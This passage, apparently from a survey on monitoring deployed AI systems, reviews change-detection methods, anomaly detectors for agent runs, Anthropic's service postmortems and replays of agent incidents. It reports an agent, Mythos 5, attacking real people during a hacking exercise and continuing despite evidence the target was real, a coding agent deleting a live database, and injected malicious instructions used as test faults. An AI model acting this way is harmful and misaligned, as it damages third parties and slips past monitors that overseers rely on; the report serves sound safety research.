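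In tests on altered versions of nine open models, the method reached an area under the curve of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. It still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning. In the same experiment, model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67 a year, much higher than its earlier score of 0.670. The earlier score was therefore partly due to the temperature setting, though the two experiments also used different models and changes.

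The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial services. Two other services hid the start of the model's output, so the method couldn't work on them.

### When a correct alarm doesn't matter

A detector that can pick up one step of fine-tuning will flag changes that no user would care about. The model did change, so these aren't false alarms, but it still takes an accuracy test to find out whether the model got worse. The two kinds of test work well together because a change check that costs cents can run every hour and trigger a larger accuracy benchmark only when it detects a change. Neither would detect a fault in an agent's own tools or stored data, because both examine only the model.

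Other methods look for one particular kind of change. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider is secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers also choose different temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words, and these choices change the text too. The method has four steps:

1. Run the advertised model locally and measure how surprising it finds each of the provider's replies. This requires downloadable weights.
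2. Find the one temperature at which the replies are, on average, about as surprising as expected. This cancels most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. Count the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold set from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 services that the researchers judged honest. They then simulated a provider that replaced 10% of replies. With 200 requests, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. The researchers also tried model equality testing in two cases, with its threshold raised to tolerate the same legitimate settings, and it never detected a 10% swap.

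The three failures show that detection can depend heavily on a provider's settings. With default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens, the method caught a 10% swap to Qwen3.6-27B, an older model, 69% of the time when the replacement replies came from one provider. It never caught the swap when they came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

### Detecting abnormal agent runs

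Methods for detecting abnormal agent runs use the sequence of actions as well as the text. TraceAegis, for example, checks each run against rules learned from earlier runs. Liu and colleagues tested it on the clinic agent described earlier and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they wrote ordinary requests and recorded 1,300 normal runs.

They also produced 300 abnormal runs per agent. Half contained unfamiliar sequences of actions, caused by improper requests or by malicious instructions in a tool's reply. The other half followed familiar sequences but included choices that made no sense, such as sending a patient with back pain to a psychiatrist.

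TraceAegis, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 to check whether the actions made sense, missed 11 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs and 20 of the 300 abnormal purchasing runs. All 20 purchasing misses were familiar sequences with the wrong content. The published precision and accuracy imply that each test set also contained 300 normal runs, and that TraceAegis raised about 10 false alarms for the clinic and 21 for purchasing.

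The results depend heavily on the checking model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, about 108 of the 300 normal clinic runs would have caused false alarms. Without TraceAegis's rules, DeepSeek-V3 missed 67 abnormal clinic runs, compared with 11 with the rules, and raised about 15 false alarms. The rules therefore mainly helped it catch more anomalies.

LumiMAS, the monitor for groups of agents mentioned earlier, learns from records of normal runs without explicit rules. The records include how long each agent took, how many tokens it used and what it wrote. LumiMAS uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. The network learns to reconstruct normal runs well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

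Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. They then caused failures by attacking the agents or by asking questions likely to produce false or biased answers. Each test set had 100 normal and 100 anomalous runs.

| Failure | Anomalies missed | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 15.8% | 23.8% |
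| Invented facts | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Biased answers | 34.6% | 32.6% |
| False information in the agents' database | 39.2% | 65.4% |

For the poisoned database, LumiMAS flagged 60.8% of the anomalous runs and 65.4% of the normal ones, which is worse than guessing. A version that used only the agents' text flagged 71.2% of the anomalous runs and 28.2% of the normal ones, but an operator facing an unknown attack wouldn't know which version to use. Averaged over seven failure scenarios, including three kinds of malicious request, LumiMAS missed 23.2% of anomalies and flagged 26.7% of normal runs. A second check by a language model removed about 60% of the false alarms.

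In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal plans to detect anomalies, then tested it by having GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into other plans. In one example, a plan to change a customer's phone service also included a search for new apps to download. The detector missed about 9% of these anomalies, and its published precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It was less accurate on plans with more than ten steps. It takes 32 milliseconds per plan, which is at least 17 times faster than the language models Advani compared it with.

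Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 31,742 pairs of runs for *TrajAD*. Each pair has a correct run and an altered copy, in which a language model changed one step and then continued from the mistake. Some copies fail the task, some waste steps, and others continue when the agent should have stopped. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to distinguish correct runs from altered ones. It misclassified roughly one in six test runs and identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the original Qwen3-4B.

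### Rare and unfamiliar anomalies

In all these tests, about half the runs were anomalous. TraceAegis's precision on the clinic runs was 96.7%, but it would fall to about 3% if one run in 1,000 were anomalous, by the base-rate calculation in the previous section.

The test sets are also too small to show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as the 0.1% or so that such rare anomalies require. By the rule of three, a detector with no false alarms in 300 normal runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1%. Each LumiMAS test has 100 normal runs, so a detector with no false alarms there could still have a rate as high as about 3%.

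Solomon et al. and Advani both chose the thresholds that gave the best results on balanced data. Operators usually need higher thresholds when anomalies are rare, and the published rates don't show how many anomalies the detectors would miss at those thresholds.

It is harder to judge whether the detectors would recognize unfamiliar anomalies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD without any runs from simulated physical environments, then tested it on those runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% for a version trained on them. It was worse at identifying the faulty step (38% compared with 53%). This is good evidence that detection carries over to a new kind of task, but not that it carries over to new kinds of fault, because the same procedure created the anomalies in both cases. The detector may have learned to recognize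 how a language model writes a deliberate mistake.

Advani acknowledges a similar risk with the steps that GPT-5 inserted, and therefore also tested Trajectory Guard on failures from two outside collections. It caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures from groups of agents. But neither collection contained normal runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar format would also score well.

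In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences created by testers who were trying to cause trouble. Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal runs it flagged, so this test also measures only one of the two error rates.

Measuring both rates on natural failures would take a lot of work. If one run in 1,000 is anomalous and the detector misses 20% of anomalies, only about one run in 5,000 is a missed anomaly. People would have to inspect about 50,000 unflagged runs to find ten missed anomalies, which helps explain why researchers create anomalies deliberately.

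## Evidence from deployed systems

Deployed systems develop faults that no researcher planned. Outside observers can often see that something has changed, but usually only the provider can tell them when and why.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected from their hourly checks occurred on 29 of the 189 endpoints, which belonged to 10 providers. The average endpoint was in the study for less than three months, so the whole study covers 42.8 endpoint-years. These are the results for five of the providers:

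| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

No provider confirmed a change, so the researchers couldn't count false alarms. They therefore set a high limit of 12 standard deviations. A looser rule would have been risky because the study made about 375,000 hourly comparisons. If one in 10,000 had caused a false alarm, false alarms alone could have accounted for all 37 changes. The strict rule probably missed some smaller changes, but the study can't show how many. The laboratory accuracy figures don't help because they came from a different rule.

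The overall rate is also less certain than it would be with 37 independent changes, because one update can affect several endpoints. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model. The 95% interval would be about 0.6 to 1.2 changes per endpoint-year if the changes were independent, and about 0.5 to 1.3 if they typically came in pairs.

Some of the changes may not have mattered to users. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

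### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A routing bug starts sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs |
| August 25–26 | Two updates introduce bugs in how servers choose tokens |
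| August 29 | A routine change in how servers share the load makes the routing bug worse |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2–4 | Anthropic reverses one token bug, starts to fix the routing and reverses the other token bug for Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic reverses the second token bug for Opus 3 |
| September 16 | The routing fix finishes reaching Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud |

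One token bug could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The other sometimes discarded the most likely token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and then fail.

The share of traffic affected depends on whether it is measured by user or by request. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, although the share of requests misrouted never exceeded 16%. Even at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 50 messages would have a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted if each were routed independently. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

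Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults because they were noisy and did not run continuously on the live service, and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also says privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how hard the routing bug would have been to detect at first. If the wrong server raised the failure rate from 5% to 30%, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall failure rate would rise from 5% to 5.2%. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 190,000 runs before the change and as many after it. With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate would be 9%, and about 630 runs on each side would be enough. All these runs would have to pass through the same routing as users' requests, because a test on a separate server could not find the bug.

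Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run them continuously on live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before it releases new software. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

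### Faults outside the model

In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained of declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, without giving the share of traffic that each one affected:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on April 7.
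- On March 26, it introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the coding worse. It removed the instruction on April 20.

None of these changes affected the model when other companies' programs used it through Anthropic's programming interface (API). A monitor like the one Chauvin and colleagues used would therefore not have detected them.

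The bug also got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a benchmark that starts each run in a new session would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce.

The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction. Repeated sweeps of the 500 coding tasks described earlier had a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the drop was 3 points on a benchmark with similar variation, detecting it with 80% power would take about four sweeps of each version. A drop in one evaluation out of many could also be a false alarm. But removing an instruction has little downside, so Anthropic could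 reasonably act on weak evidence.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort after its tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. More repeated trials would have measured the loss in quality more precisely, but could not have shown whether it was worth accepting.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version that the public uses.

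A decline can also come from changes in how people use a system. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The company's main product metrics had shown no immediate sign of a problem. Engineers found no single large fault, but they did find slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarized a long conversation to free up space, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Users could therefore get worse results on average even if the model and software stayed the same.

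In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, says he traced another problem, which the investigation did not find, to a version released on October 1, 2025. He reported it, with benchmarks, in January 2026, after OpenAI had published its findings on October 31.

### Complaints and public trackers

The number of complaints depends on both how often the system fails and how easy it is to complain. At the start of its investigation, OpenAI improved and publicized the feedback command in Codex to get more reports. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. An increase in complaints after such a change would not show that Codex had become worse.

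Public trackers run the same tasks on a schedule, but frequent testing is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. Its developer stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

Readers may also notice only the most dramatic results. Suppose a site tracks 50 models that never change, and their daily scores vary independently. On any given day, there is an 82% chance that at least one model has its lowest score in 30 days, so someone could post a graph of an apparent decline on most days.

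Faults like Anthropic's routing bug would also be hard for small trackers to detect. If 0.8% of traffic were misrouted, a tracker sending 100 independent requests a day would reach a wrong server less than once a day on average. Changes in access can also interrupt a tracker. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token tests there.

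### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%.

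In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. One transcript can't show whether this was a freak result or what the model would usually do in that position. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed it:

1. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the code, and took the summary of earlier work that the model would normally continue from.
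2. They added between 0 and 16 facts indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions.
4. They repeated this 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information, and counted how often the attack continued.

Even with 16 added facts, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% interval 87% to 100%). When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, interval 4% to 30%). The original behavior was therefore not a chance result, and the instruction changed it far more than the added facts did. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person, so its answers predicted its behavior poorly.

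Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In a separate incident that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

These are *conditional rates*: they apply only after a run has reached a particular point. The chance that a new run ends in an attack is

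P(attack) = P(reaching that point) × P(continuing from it)

If only one run in 43 reaches such a point and the model always continues, the overall rate is about 2%. With a single observed case, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.4% to 12%. These figures apply only to the original exercise, which was difficult and combined open internet access with disabled safeguards. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require knowing how often users create similar situations.

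The rate also depends on details of the replay. The original summary had described real people as "personas", and the researchers replaced such wording before adding any facts. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's simulation of another incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but the newer models' rates differed widely between them.

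The newer models were also more likely to recognize that the 100 scenarios were tests of their behavior, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Incident databases

Replication can also test whether a reported cause is plausible. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents with AI agents, checked them against more detailed sources, and corrected 76. Another two contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

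The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 simulations, nearly all with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. One simulation is based on a case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. Its test program shares the live database, while the control's uses a temporary one. Current models destroyed the live data in about half the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

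Across all the simulations, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with a hazard, compared with at most 1% of control runs. This is good evidence that the hazards can cause the harm. But the higher percentages cover only runs with a hazard, so they don't show how often agents cause harm in normal work.

Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the simulations. In the main experiment, the five models reproduced it at least once in 57 of 108 simulations (53%). The 89% also includes 23 simulations in which only older or weaker models reproduced the harm and 16 in which it occurred after further changes, such as allowing the agent more turns.

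Incident databases rarely record how much the systems are used, so a rising count may not mean a rising failure rate. Wang and colleagues' collection has 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. If people used agents three times as much in the second period, the number of incidents per use fell. Reporting may also have changed. Pan and colleagues recommend that incident registries publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls alongside the incidents.

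The contents of the database depend on who reports incidents. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 88 involved an adversary, while 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker. Security researchers look for attacks and customers report lost data, so neither group provides a balanced sample of failures.

The total also depends on how an incident is defined. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of 18 publicly documented incidents, counts repeated occurrences of the same behavior within an incident only once, and states that it can't estimate how common such behavior is. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents across seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four of the runs. Those four runs help measure how consistently the model behaved, but they aren't four independent situations.

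An incident rate can be misleading even when its denominator is known. Anthropic found the first three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found four incidents in total, or one in 120 million. Most of the larger set probably offered little opportunity for such an attack, so the lower rate is a poor estimate of the risk when an agent has a hacking task and internet access.

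The larger scan found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but finding four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain undiscovered.

### Agreement and conflict with controlled tests

Live records and controlled tests both show that hardware and serving software can affect a model's results. OpenAI found slightly worse performance on older machines, and Kaplan found shifts of up to 3 points between servers in experiments. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that a change can be detectable without making a model noticeably worse, as with the Chutes endpoint and the 8-bit version of Llama.

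Faults can be harder to detect in deployed systems than in most of the controlled tests, where the researchers changed the model for every request. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests, and at that rate 24 independent hourly readings have an 82% chance of including no affected request. A detector that can recognize one step of fine-tuning could therefore miss a fault that gives thousands of people bad answers.

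Real incidents have also exposed gaps in safety testing. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict misbehavior as severe as that of Mythos 5. When the company later ran its monitors on the incidents, those that could block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. The detector tests that insert faulty steps into ordinary plans don't measure this weakness, since those plans contain no argument that the faulty step is harmless.
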